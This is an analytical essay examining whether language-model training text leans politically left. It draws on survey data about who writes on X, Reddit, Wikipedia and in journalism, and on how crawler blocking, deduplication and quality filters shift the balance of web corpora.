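Hanania's best-known claim is that liberals have a culture of reading and conservatives have one of television, radio and, more recently, podcasts. *Conservatives Still Don't Read, but Now Listen to Rogan* (June 2025) updated the claim with new Pew Research Center data, which showed that Fox News still dominated among Republicans and that Democrats were still much more likely to read newspapers. Hanania counts the success of right-wing podcasts as a confirmed prediction, but the 2025 chapter says that the theory "would have predicted" it, which is less impressive than predicting it in advance.

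Some conservatives agree that their side writes less of the web's text but explain it differently. The Pamphleteer's *What Divides Us* attributes this to an oral tradition that is strongest in the American South, and denies that it reflects a lack of education.

Other evidence makes the divide look smaller. Skeptic Research Center's *Political Orientation and Information Sources* reports that liberals use newspapers and magazines slightly more, but that liberals, moderates and conservatives all use television and social media most. Research by Andy Guess, summarized in AllSides' *Republicans and Democrats read a lot of the same news* (2020), found that most people of either party read little about politics. A 2019 survey reported in Axios' *Echo chambers are getting worse* (2020) found that Americans on the right used cable news and print more, while those on the left used digital outlets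 more. The right's greater use of print counts against the idea that conservatives don't read, but reading printed newspapers would not put their views on the web. In *Searching for Alternative Facts*, Tripodi observed two Republican groups whose members examined media texts closely and critically.

More fundamentally, reading habits don't show who writes, since one columnist can have a million readers. Audience size affects how much gets written mainly through money, because publications need readers in order to pay their writers. Star Tribune's *Conservative media has an audience problem* notes that many right-leaning survey respondents don't seem to recognize print publications aimed at them. Publications that their intended readers don't recognize will struggle to employ many writers.

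If developers transcribed podcasts and videos on a large scale, they could undo much of the effect on models, because the right is strong in spoken media. At 150 words a minute, a three-hour podcast comes to 27,000 words, about as many as 30 newspaper articles. Some transcripts are already on the web. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts Common Crawl pages into 24 formats, one of which is for written records of speech, including podcasts, interviews and court hearings. Pages that mainly describe a video go in a different category, together with incomplete and paywalled pages. A crawler that collects only such a description misses what the speaker said. Sorting the transcripts in a corpus by political side would show how much conservative speech it contains.

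### Scripture, law and old books

Conservatives could object that much of the world's writing is already conservative. They could point to religious texts, legal opinions, business writing, free-market economics, and centuries of books by people who took for granted views now considered conservative. Hobart concedes part of this, saying that economics helped conservatives turn some of their instincts into precise arguments.

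Some of these genres take up less of the web than of a library. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) examined more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots and found finance, law and science among the least represented subjects. Home pages, news articles and blogs made up over 65 percent of the documents. Developers can change these proportions by adding other collections. In the Polish corpus described in *Polish ModernBERT* (2026), law and public affairs made up 22 percent of the hand-picked text but only 6 percent of the text from Common Crawl. But most legal text expresses no political view, and economics professors are mostly on the left.

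Religious writing is the stronger part of the objection, since the clergy is one of the most Republican occupations. Wettig and colleagues sort web pages by their most prominent topic, with separate categories for religion and politics. A sermon on marriage would probably go under religion, so a count of political documents alone would miss the conservative views in it.

Old books matter because a view can be present in text without anyone arguing for it. Novels, etiquette guides and wedding notices in 1900 all assumed that a marriage joined a man and a woman, though nobody needed to write against gay marriage. A model learns from those assumptions as well as from arguments. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers prompted one with the period phrase "the Jewish question in Galicia", it produced a stock figure of the time, the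 Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. This prejudice shouldn't be equated with conservatism, but it shows that a model trained only on old text picks up old attitudes.

Current models are trained on a great deal of newer text. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) assembled 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, almost all from Harvard Library's scanned books. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger project that used text from before 1931, which Luo and colleagues put at 260 billion tokens. That is less than 1 percent of the more than 30 trillion tokens that Meta reported for Llama 4. More old text exists than these projects collected, but it would take many times as much to rival the modern web.

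Books may still have had an effect when they made up more of the training data. Werdmuller noted in *AI language models are rife with political biases* (2023) that Google's models tended to be more socially conservative than others, possibly in part because Google had trained them on books. But not all old writing is conservative. Hobart gives the example of Herbert Spencer, who coined "survival of the fittest" and used it to argue for less regulation. Spencer sounds conservative today, but in Victorian times he counted as a liberal.

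### A story that could fit any outcome

Hobart also gives examples of earlier media that leaned conservative. Radio listeners in the mid-1920s heard that President Coolidge was handling the economy well, and *Time* reported for years that Chiang Kai-shek was about to defeat the Chinese communists. If conservative temperament reliably leads to less text and less influence over the media, these cases need a separate explanation, such as who owned the magazines or which side educated people supported.

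Hobart's kind of explanation could also fit the opposite result. If language models had leaned right, a writer could have said that traditions accumulate commentary for centuries, that businesses fill the web with their own pages, and that progressives are too busy organizing to write. Econlib's *The Missing Right-Wing Firms* (2021) makes a related objection to Hanania's account of liberal dominance, arguing that competition normally produces more variety than we see. It blames discrimination law for discouraging openly right-wing companies.

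The two explanations make different predictions on issues where the right wants change, such as school vouchers. If proposing change takes more words, most of the writing on vouchers should favor them. If graduates' politics matters more, most of it should take the left's side and oppose them, as on other issues where educated people side with the left. Counting the documents for and against vouchers, and comparing the result with the same count for gay marriage, would help to separate the two explanations.

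## What do surveys show about who writes online?

Surveys usually ask people which sites they use. This is weak evidence of who writes on those sites, because most users of a site post rarely or never. In 2024, 65 percent of Americans on X (formerly Twitter) said they never post there, and 14 percent said they post at least some political content, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans Navigate Politics on TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram*.

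The two American parties make a convenient baseline because they are close in size. *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)* (Nadeem, 2026) puts Democrats at 47 percent of adults and Republicans at 43 percent, counting people who lean towards a party. From 2022 to 2025 they were about even. No survey samples people who write web pages in general, so the evidence comes from groups that researchers can reach, such as social media users, journalists, professors and Wikipedia's editors.

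### A few people write most of the posts

Pew Research Center surveyed 2,791 American adults on Twitter for *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019) and matched their answers to their accounts. The median user tweeted twice a month. The most active tenth tweeted a median of 138 times a month and wrote 80 percent of all the tweets.

When so few people write so much, a small difference between two groups can become a large difference in how much they write. Suppose a site has 1,000 liberal and 1,000 conservative users. As in Pew's data, heavy posters write 138 posts a month and everyone else writes two. The only difference is that 120 of the liberals are heavy posters, compared with 80 of the conservatives.

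| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy posters | 120 | 80 |
| Posts by heavy posters | 16,560 | 11,040 |
| Posts by everyone else | 1,760 | 1,840 |
| All posts | 18,320 | 12,880 |
| Share of all posts | 59% | 41% |

A hypothetical site has equal numbers of liberal and conservative users, and the typical user in each group writes two posts a month. A survey of who uses the site would find it balanced, but liberals could still write 59 percent of the text if more of them were heavy posters. If the liberal heavy posters also wrote about twice as much as the conservative ones (157 posts a month against 79), the liberal share would rise to 72 percent.

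The balance can also shift when a small number of users leave. In the first version of the example, if 80 of the 120 liberal heavy posters closed their accounts, the liberal share would fall from 59 to 36 percent, even though the other 96 percent of the site's users kept posting as before.

### Twitter before Elon Musk bought it

Pew Research Center's *Differences in How Democrats and Republicans Behave on Twitter* covered 3,518 adults with public accounts from November 2019 to September 2020. Among the most active tenth of each party's users, Democrats typically posted 157 tweets a month and Republicans 79. The most active tenth of all users wrote 92 percent of the tweets.

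Pew's studies from this period found a larger Democratic majority the closer they came to measuring political text:

| Measure | Period | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | November 2018 | 60% | 35% |
| Most active tenth of users | November 2019 to September 2020 | 69% | 26% |
| Political tweets | May 2020 to May 2021 | 85% | 13% |

The last row comes from a chart in Pew Research Center's *Politics on Twitter* (2022), as reported in Hedgeye's *NewsWire* (2022), an investor newsletter. The study's text gives only a lower limit of 70 percent for Democrats' share of political tweets. Researchers collected nearly a million tweets from 942 users and trained a classifier to pick out the political ones. A quarter of the users, about 235 people, wrote 99 percent of the political tweets, so a few unusually busy Democrats could have moved the party's share by several points.

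Politics made up a similar share of tweets for the typical Democrat and the typical Republican. Democrats wrote more political tweets mainly because more of them used the site and because, as the 2020 study found, the most active Democrats tweeted more than the most active Republicans. People aged 50 and over were about a quarter of users but wrote 78 percent of the political tweets.

Many of these political tweets were retweets. According to *Politics on Twitter*, 44 percent of retweets were political, compared with only 8 percent of original tweets. Retweets raise the tweet count but add no new writing, so the 85 percent figure may not describe the original political text.

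It is also unclear how long the heavy posters had been so Democratic. In the 2019 study, 61 percent of the most active tenth of users were Democrats, as were 60 percent of the other users. The later studies sampled different people and covered an election campaign, the pandemic and the protests after the murder of George Floyd, which may have drawn in more Democrats.

Twitter attracted more Democrats, and they were also more liberal than Democrats who didn't use it. In 2020, 60 percent of Democrats on Twitter called themselves liberal, compared with 43 percent of other Democrats. Republicans on and off the site were about equally conservative, so party labels alone understate how far Twitter users leaned left.

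### How posting on X changed by 2024

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. The best evidence on how its writers changed comes from Petter Törnberg's *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (2025), which uses the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US citizens before and after presidential elections. The survey picks people at random from residential addresses. In 2020, 7,449 people completed the post-election interview, and in 2024, 4,964 did.

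The survey asked which platforms people used, how they had voted and, for Facebook and Twitter only, how often they visited and posted about politics. Törnberg turned the posting answers into scores, from 20 for people who posted several times a day through 10, 5 and 2 down to 0 for those who never did. The partisan lean of the posts is then

lean = 100 × Σ(w × p × v) / Σ(w × p)

where w is the person's survey weight, p is the posting score, and v is 1 for a Democratic voter, −1 for a Republican voter and 0 for anyone else. With equal survey weights, one Biden voter who posted several times a day counts as much as ten Trump voters in the lowest posting category. People who never post don't count at all.

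On this measure, Democrats led by roughly 45 points in 2020. If everyone who posted had voted for one of the two main parties, that lead would mean about 72 percent of posts came from Democratic voters and 28 percent from Republicans. By 2024, Republicans had a modest lead, a swing of about 50 points. A later version of the analysis puts the swing at more than 70 points, so its direction is much more certain than its size.

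X's user base still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024, but the Democrats who stayed posted far less. Most of this change would not have shown up in a survey that measured only whether people used X.

One weakness is that few people in the survey post about politics on X. Only about a fifth of American adults use it, and about a quarter of those post about politics, so the 2024 sample probably contained around 250 such people. The most frequent posters among them counted ten times as much as the least frequent. People also reported their own posting, on a scale that puts someone who posts three times a day in the same category as someone who posts 50 times. This may be one reason the Democratic lead in 2020 looks smaller here than in Pew's count of actual tweets.

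Facebook changed much less, shifting modestly towards Republicans. The people who felt warmest towards the Republican Party and coldest towards the Democrats posted there most often in both years. For Reddit, Törnberg could measure only who used the site. Its users leaned clearly Democratic in 2024, but less than in 2020. Smaller platforms, grouped as "other", moved about 20 points towards the Democrats, probably because liberals joined sites such as Bluesky and conservatives returned from sites such as Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network.

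On both Facebook and X, people who felt most strongly for one party and against the other posted the most about politics. Political posts on these platforms therefore overrepresent committed people on both sides, and moderates are the most underrepresented group.

### Who uses each platform now

Pew's surveys show that Republicans have gone from less likely to more likely than Democrats to use X. In *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, Gottfried and Park (2025) report that 24 percent of Republicans and 19 percent of Democrats used X, based on a survey of 5,022 adults from February to June 2025. Two years earlier, the figures were 20 percent of Republicans and 26 percent of Democrats. In a separate survey, 12 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats visited X every day.

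Truth Social and Bluesky are more one-sided but much smaller. Techyes' *Pew social media landscape 2025* reports that, in the same research, 6 percent of Republicans and 1 percent of Democrats used Truth Social, while 8 percent of Democrats and 1 percent of Republicans used Bluesky. Democrats were also more likely to use Reddit and Threads, Meta's rival to X.

Of these platforms, Reddit probably matters most for the claim about training text, because it consists largely of long written discussions that anyone can read without an account. Much of Facebook requires a login, which keeps crawlers out. About four in ten college graduates use Reddit, compared with 15 percent of those with a high school education or less.

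These figures describe users, but no comparable survey has measured how much Democrats and Republicans write on Reddit, where most people use pseudonyms. Users and writers differed so much on X that Reddit's writers could be either much more Democratic than its users or close to evenly split.

### Why text from before 2022 still matters

Training corpora accumulate text over many years, so the reversal on X is not strong evidence against the claim that conservatives write less. Common Crawl has archived pages since 2008, and a crawl made this year can include a forum thread from 2015 that is still online.

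Suppose a site has ten years of posts, with the same amount of text from each year. If Democrats wrote 72 percent of the text in the first eight years and 48 percent in the last two, they wrote 67 percent of the whole archive. Republicans would have to write slightly more than half of the new text for many years to offset the earlier imbalance.

This example probably exaggerates the delay. Pew's 2019 study suggests that Twitter's heavy posters were less Democratic before the 2020 campaign than during it, and a growing site has more text from recent years than from early ones. Developers can also give recent pages more weight. Still, a change in who writes online reaches the corpora slowly, and it can't explain away a lean in models trained mostly on older text.

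### Journalists and professors

Articles, reports and books are longer than social media posts, and a smaller group of people writes them for a living. The best-known survey of American journalists is *The American Journalist*, which researchers have repeated about once a decade since 1971. In early 2022, Willnat, Weaver and Wilhoit surveyed 1,600 journalists and found that 36 percent were Democrats and 3.4 percent were Republicans. In 1971 the figures were 36 and 26 percent.

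The Democratic share was almost the same as half a century earlier, while the Republican share had nearly disappeared. About half of the journalists in 2022 called themselves independents, which is the survey's main weakness as a measure of their politics. Some of them surely lean towards a party, and others may avoid a party label for professional reasons. But even if every independent were neutral, Democrats would outnumber Republicans by more than ten to one.

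A reporter's party doesn't necessarily determine what the reporter writes. Hassell, Holbein and Miles (2020), in *There is no liberal media bias in which news stories political journalists choose to cover*, emailed newspaper journalists on behalf of a fictional candidate and varied how they described the candidate's ideology. The journalists were mostly on the left, but they were about as willing to cover a conservative as a progressive. This is good evidence about who gets an interview, but the experiment didn't test which words journalists then use or which policy questions they consider worth an article. Those choices would matter more to a model learning from the text.

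Estimates of professors' party affiliation depend on which colleges researchers include. For *Homogenous* (2018), Mitchell Langbert looked up the voter registrations of 8,688 professors at 51 leading liberal arts colleges and found 10.4 registered Democrats for every Republican. About 40 percent of the professors were not registered with either party, and small elite colleges are not typical. For *The Social and Political Views of American Professors*, Gross and Simmons surveyed 1,417 professors in 2006, including some at community colleges, and found that 51 percent were Democrats and 14 percent were Republicans, a ratio of less than four to one. That survey is now 20 years old.

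Professors and journalists lean much further left than the users of any large platform. It is harder to say how much this lean shows up in political text. Most of what professors publish is technical and has no political content. Journalists write far more about politics, and news sites are a large part of the web. But marketers, pastors, lawyers, small-business owners and people in many other occupations also write for the web, and no survey covers them together.

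### What each party reads

Audiences matter here because they pay for writers. In March 2025, Pew asked about 9,500 adults which of 30 news sources they regularly used. Hanania notes in a commentary on the results that Fox News led the second source among Republicans, ABC, by 30 points. CNN was the top source among Democrats, but two others were within two points of it. Joe Rogan's podcast reached 22 percent of Republicans, the same share as CBS. Ten sources each reached more than 22 percent of Democrats.

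The Democratic audience is spread over many outlets, each with its own staff, while the Republican audience is concentrated on one very large outlet. If each newsroom publishes a few dozen articles a day regardless of how many people read them, the outlets with left-leaning audiences will publish more text in total, even if the two audiences are the same size. This is an inference, since Pew asked about audiences and not about output, but it fits the finding by Ceron and colleagues that most of the popular US news outlets lean left. The main weakness of Pew's survey for this purpose is its fixed list of sources, which leaves out small conservative sites and local papers.

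### Wikipedia

Volunteers write Wikipedia, one of the largest reference works on the web, and developers often give it extra weight when training language models. Nobody regularly surveys the editors about which party they support, so researchers have mostly inferred editors' politics from the articles.

*Is Wikipedia Biased?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2012) examined about 28,000 articles on American politics as they stood in January 2011. It measured each article's slant using phrases that one party in Congress had used much more than the other. An article with many of the Democrats' phrases and few of the Republicans' scored as leaning Democratic. Wikipedia's early political articles leaned Democratic on average, but by 2011 the whole collection had moved close to balance. This was mostly because newer articles leaned Republican, rather than because editors had corrected the old ones.

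In a second study, *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018), Greenstein and Zhu compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on the same subjects in Wikipedia and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Wikipedia's articles leaned more towards the Democrats, but they were much longer, and the two sources hardly differed in bias per word. The difference in bias between paired articles was smaller when editors had revised the Wikipedia article many times.

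The total number of slanted phrases in an article, as well as their rate, could affect a language model trained on it. A long article contains more slanted phrases than a short one, but also more neutral text around them. The weakness of both studies is the phrase list, which dates from a Congress of the mid-2000s and includes some party favourites, like "estate tax", that are also neutral names.

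David Rozado's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, measured tone instead. Rozado had a language model rate the sentiment of Wikipedia passages that mention any of 1,628 terms for public figures or institutions. Passages that named right-leaning American politicians, judges and journalists were somewhat more negative than those that named left-leaning ones, a difference Rozado calls mild to moderate. He found no such difference for British members of parliament or for American think tanks.

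Rozado's method can't separate editors' slant from the effect of events on an article's tone. An accurate article about a politician convicted of a crime will be negative, so if one party had more scandals in the period, articles about its members would be more negative even if the editors had no slant. The method also relies on a language model to judge tone, and that model could be politically biased.

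In *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd*, Greenstein, Gu and Zhu (2021) inferred Wikipedia editors' political slant from the phrases they added. Editors tended to work on articles that leaned the opposite way from their own edits. Over time the content became more moderate, mainly because the most slanted editors contributed less. This should limit the slant caused by an unbalanced group of editors, but only on articles where people on both sides are still willing to argue.

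Together, these studies find that Wikipedia has a political lean, but a much smaller one than the ten-to-one ratios among journalists and professors. Evidently, a politically unbalanced group of writers can produce fairly balanced articles when a site has strict rules on neutrality and sources. Writers' politics are therefore a poor substitute for measuring the text itself.

### Where conservatives have the advantage

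Right-leaning people outnumber left-leaning people among those who post about news to large online followings. Pew's *America's News Influencers* (2024) sampled 500 people who regularly post about news and have at least 100,000 followers on some platform. It classified 27 percent as right-leaning and 21 percent as left-leaning, while the rest expressed no clear orientation.

The right has a larger lead in audience size. *The right dominates the online media ecosystem* (2025), from Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, covers 320 podcasts and online shows with a political slant. The right-leaning shows had nearly five times as many total followers as the left-leaning ones. That total counts a person once for every show and platform they follow, and Media Matters classed some shows that are mainly about comedy or sport as right-leaning. The group also has an interest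 in portraying the right as dominant, but no plausible correction for these problems would reverse such a large gap.

Most of this reach comes through speech, which becomes training text only if someone transcribes it. Having more followers also doesn't make a host produce more words.

X differs from some other platforms because its content is written. Pew Research Center found that in 2024, 9 percent of Republican users and 5 percent of Democratic users of X said all or most of what they posted was political. Among users who posted about politics, 54 percent of Republicans and 33 percent of Democrats said feeling welcome was a major reason they did so. Pew also found that Republicans were three times as likely in 2024 as in 2021 to call the platform good for democracy.

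Pew found that 69 percent of left-leaning influencers had joined Bluesky, compared with 15 percent of conservative influencers, according to All Global News' *Left-Leaning Influencers on Bluesky & X (Twitter)*. Most left-leaning influencers kept their X accounts, however, and few readers followed them to Bluesky. By August 2026 only 1 percent of American adults regularly got news on Bluesky, compared with 10 percent on X and 9 percent on Reddit, according to Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026).

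### Outside the United States

Comparable data for other countries are scarce. Törnberg's analysis covers only US citizens, and Pew's posting studies cover US adults. No equivalent study weights a national sample in another country by how much each political side writes.

The best British evidence on social media users comes from Mellon and Prosser. *Twitter and Facebook are not representative of the general population* (2017) used the 2015 British Election Study, which interviewed a random sample of people face to face. Social media users were more liberal than other people and, when they voted, more likely to support Labour. These political differences were no longer statistically significant after allowing for age, sex and education. In Britain at that time, users seem to have leaned left because young graduates, who leaned left, used social media more, not because being on the left itself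 drew people to it.

Surveys of journalists are more common. Thurman, Cornia and Kunert (2016) surveyed 700 British journalists for *Journalists in the UK* and found that 53 percent placed themselves on the left and 23 percent on the right. The ratio of left to right is far lower than among American journalists, perhaps because several of Britain's largest newspapers are openly conservative. The British journalists placed themselves on a scale instead of naming a party, so the two countries' figures are not strictly comparable.

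Herman van de Werfhorst's *Are universities left-wing bastions?* (2020) used survey data from across Europe to compare professors with other professionals. Professors were more left-wing and more socially liberal, but their views varied about as much as views within other professions. The gap between professors and other professionals was clearest among those with degrees in fields such as medicine, science, economics and law. It was much less clear among social scientists, who are usually the main target of complaints about left-wing universities.

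## Does collecting and filtering web text add to the imbalance or reduce it?

Suppose a small-town newspaper publishes a column online opposing a rise in property tax. Before a language model can learn from that column, a crawler has to fetch it and a program has to recognize it as English. Other programs then remove duplicates, check the column against a blocklist and filter it for quality. If it is still in the dataset, the developer decides how many times to train the model on it.

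Collecting and filtering web text shift its political balance in different directions. A copy of an early OpenAI quality filter gives slightly lower scores to text from Republican counties. But right-leaning news sites are more likely to allow AI crawlers than left-leaning sites are, and much more likely than neutral ones. There seems to be no published measurement of the political balance of the same web text before and after every step, so the net effect is unknown.

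### Which sites let crawlers in

A website can post a file called robots.txt that tells each crawler which pages it may fetch. Obeying the file is voluntary, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also checked the million most visited websites in September 2025 and found that 10.6 percent blocked GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and 9.5 percent blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler.

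News sites block crawlers much more often than other sites do. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied 3,668 outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for political slant. They found that 58 percent of the neutral outlets blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, compared with 19.6 percent of the left-leaning outlets and 4.1 percent of the right-leaning ones.

At those rates, a pool of 200 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning outlets would shrink to 161 and 96. Blocking would therefore reduce the imbalance but not remove it, lowering the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning outlets from 2 to about 1.7. Neutral outlets would shrink far more, with only 42 of every 100 remaining.

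The difference between left and right depends on how researchers classify the sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also used scores for about 15,200 websites, based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared their links on Twitter. Of the sites with strongly Democratic audiences, 7.3 percent blocked GPTBot, compared with 7 percent of those with strongly Republican audiences and 18.5 percent of those with mixed audiences. Both measures show blocking by sites in the center, but only the first shows more blocking on the left than on the right.

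Counting outlets also ignores their size, and large sites block more often than small ones. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) accounted for size in *LLMs as Gatekeepers* by weighting 8,082 news sites by their 2022 search traffic. The sites that blocked AI companies were mostly large, reliable and centrist or center-left. As they blocked access, the news available to ChatGPT and Perplexity shifted to the right, while the news available to Gemini hardly changed. However, the study covers only the crawlers that fetch pages for live answers, not those that collect training data.

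Reputable news sites also block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compares 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60 percent of the reputable sites completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The reputable group includes both center-left and center-right outlets, so this isn't a comparison of left and right.

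Robots.txt files may also make misinformation sites look more open than they are, because some servers refuse to send pages to a crawler whatever the file says. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, about a quarter of both reputable and misinformation sites refused. But reputable sites were more likely to block an older Anthropic crawler (18 percent did, compared with 10 percent of misinformation sites).

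Several of the largest conservative newspapers block AI crawlers. Tobitt (2026) reported in Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* that the New York Post, the Wall Street Journal, the Daily Mail and the Telegraph blocked every AI crawler checked, as did the New York Times and the BBC. Fox News, GB News and the Drudge Report allowed all of them, and so did Politico and The Independent. Only nine of the 50 biggest sites allowed Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, so recent Common Crawl archives should contain little of the best-known news from either side.

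Blocking has had less effect on the older text in Common Crawl's archive. The share of reputable sites that block an AI crawler rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to nearly 60 percent in May 2025, but the archive goes back much further. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational pages selected from Common Crawl. More than 20 percent of its pre-2024 text came from sites that now block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, and that text is still in the collection.

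They also compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes. Strongly right-wing content rose from 19.3 to 24.8 percent, and strongly left-wing content rose from 18.9 to 22.4 percent. These percentages presumably refer to text from sites with a political rating, because most websites have none. The right-wing share grew slightly more, which is consistent with an effect of blocking, but the comparison can't show that blocking was the cause.

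### What publishers sell

A publisher that blocks crawlers can still sell its articles to a developer. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post and The Times of London, announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI in 2024. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that all three newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others. If OpenAI trains on those newspapers, its training data includes a good deal of professional conservative writing that is missing from recent Common Crawl archives.

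Four months later, Tobitt reported a count in which the Journal and the Post also blocked OpenAI. The papers may have changed their robots.txt files, or one of the counts may have misread them. Anthony Katsur of IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising, told publishers that many robots.txt files contain typos and other errors. A publisher could also deliver its articles directly, and then its robots.txt file would not reflect the deal.

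Licensing could also bring left-leaning news back into training data. In the Media Research Center's 2025 list of deals, left-leaning outlets far outnumbered right-leaning ones. But a deal may not cover training. *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, an analysis of large publishers by the consultancy FT Strategies, lists 30 agreements for AI or AI search. It also found that 39 publishers fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, but only 16 blocked its search crawler, which suggests that many are more willing to appear in search results than to supply training text. Without the contracts, we cannot tell how many of the deals on either list supply training text.

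### Language, duplicates and blocklists

Once a crawler has collected the newspaper column, a language detector estimates how likely the text is to be English and discards it if the estimate is too low. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested four language detectors and six quality filters for *AboutMe*. They used 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, so they could compare what happened to the pages of, for example, pastors and software engineers.

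fastText, a widely used language detector, gave some of its highest scores to pages by religious writers. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, they kept 32 percent of the pages by self-described Christians. Developers normally use a much lower cutoff, so these higher scores probably have little effect in practice. The detectors gave their lowest scores to pages from Asia, partly because many of those pages mix English with another language. Removing those pages makes an English corpus more British and American, which affects which countries' politics it covers more than the balance between American parties.

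Removing duplicates discards much more text. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus, reports that 53.2 percent of documents were removed because they repeated a web address. Of the rest, 14.9 percent were empty or identical to another page, as when several newspapers carry the same article. If 200 newspapers published the property-tax column on identical pages, the corpus would keep one copy.

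Other developers treat copies as a sign of quality. The model described in *K2-V2* (2025) was trained on a web page three times if the page had two to five duplicates, eight times if it had 101 to 1,000, and ten times if it had more. The column would therefore count once in Dolma and eight times in K2-V2's training data. Pages with duplicates make up about 65 percent of the English web text in K2-V2's mix, but would make up only about a third without the repetition. Repeating these pages favors whichever side's writing other sites copy more. A researcher could find out which side that is by sorting the duplicated pages by political leaning.

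Blocklists remove pages that contain certain words or come from certain sites. Earlier research cited in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) found that lists of offensive words disproportionately remove text by and about minority groups. This probably removes more left-leaning than right-leaning text, because many of those pages discuss race or sexuality sympathetically. A list of hate sites would mostly remove far-right text. Neither effect is much evidence of how blocklists affect mainstream conservative writing.

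### What quality filters prefer

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, its 2020 model, was an influential early example. It was trained to tell text that OpenAI considered good from random Common Crawl pages by their words. The more closely a new page matched the good text, the more likely the filter was to keep it.

The choice of which text counts as good could introduce a political slant. Gururangan and colleagues built a copy of the filter, using Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText as examples of good text. OpenWebText is a collection of pages linked from popular Reddit posts. In 2016, 43 percent of Reddit's users called themselves liberal and 19 percent conservative. The four news sites that supplied the most pages to OpenWebText were the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times. A page could therefore score well partly because it resembled the news that Reddit users shared.

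Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools or from richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Each effect was small. For example, articles from areas with twice the home values scored about one percentage point higher, other things being equal. All the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

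The main analysis measured wealth, education and place, but an appendix added the county's Republican vote share in 2016. Scores fell by 1.1 percentage points for every ten-point rise in that share. A school in a county that voted 70 percent Republican would score about 4.6 points lower than a similar school in a county that voted 30 percent Republican. Once the analysis included the vote, home values and rural location no longer had significant effects.

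Gururangan and colleagues left voting out of their main model because Republican voting and rural location are so closely correlated. They thought wealth and geography were more likely than parents' politics to explain students' writing. That seems right, since most school articles are about things like sports and graduation. The result shows that the filter slightly disfavors students' writing from Republican places, and it may do the same to adults' writing, but it doesn't show that the filter disfavors conservative opinions.

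The subject of an article mattered far more than where it came from. Student opinion pieces entirely about Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. The filter also failed to separate reliable from unreliable news. An article claiming that Germany was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 93 percent. This filter is therefore unlikely to remove a right-wing site that writes in the style of a newspaper. Gururangan and colleagues took their news sources from a list that also covers political leanings, so researchers could easily compare left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in the same way.

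Lucy and colleagues found that other filters also favor some occupations over others. They trained one filter to prefer pages linked from Reddit. When it kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, it kept 32 percent of correspondents' pages and 35 percent of data scientists' pages. When it removed only the lowest-scoring tenth, it removed 26 percent of realtors' pages and 31 percent of home inspectors' pages. Most filters also slightly favored people in more prestigious occupations.

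Since journalists lean heavily Democratic, a filter that favors their pages probably favors the left. But another filter in the same study used a model trained on Wikipedia to score pages by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. It favored pages about law, God and church. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols especially favored pages by self-described atheists. The political effect of a "quality" filter therefore depends on which one the developer chooses.

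Filters also remove text from groups that lean left. *Data Caricatures* found that most of the 16 filters it tested were more likely to keep mainstream white American English than African American Language, particularly in social media posts and song lyrics. Black Americans vote mostly for Democrats. Like GPT-3's filter, these filters favor standard, edited prose, which excludes writing by many people in both parties.

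### Filters that look for educational text

Newer filters often rely on a language model's judgment of quality. For FineWeb-Edu, Meta's Llama 3 rated pages for educational value from 0 to 5, and a much smaller model was trained to predict those ratings. The filter keeps pages that score at least 3, now about a tenth of FineWeb's text. The filter for DCLM, another open corpus, selects pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, as Wettig and colleagues explain.

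Such filters change the subject matter of a corpus even though they score one page at a time. Wettig and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu's filter selected a mix of text similar to one designed to raise models' scores on a test of academic knowledge, with more science, history and health. They then trained models on text with the filter's mix of topics and formats, but without using its scores for individual pages. These models kept up to 84 percent of the improvement from filtering, so the filter works in large part by selecting certain subjects and kinds of writing.

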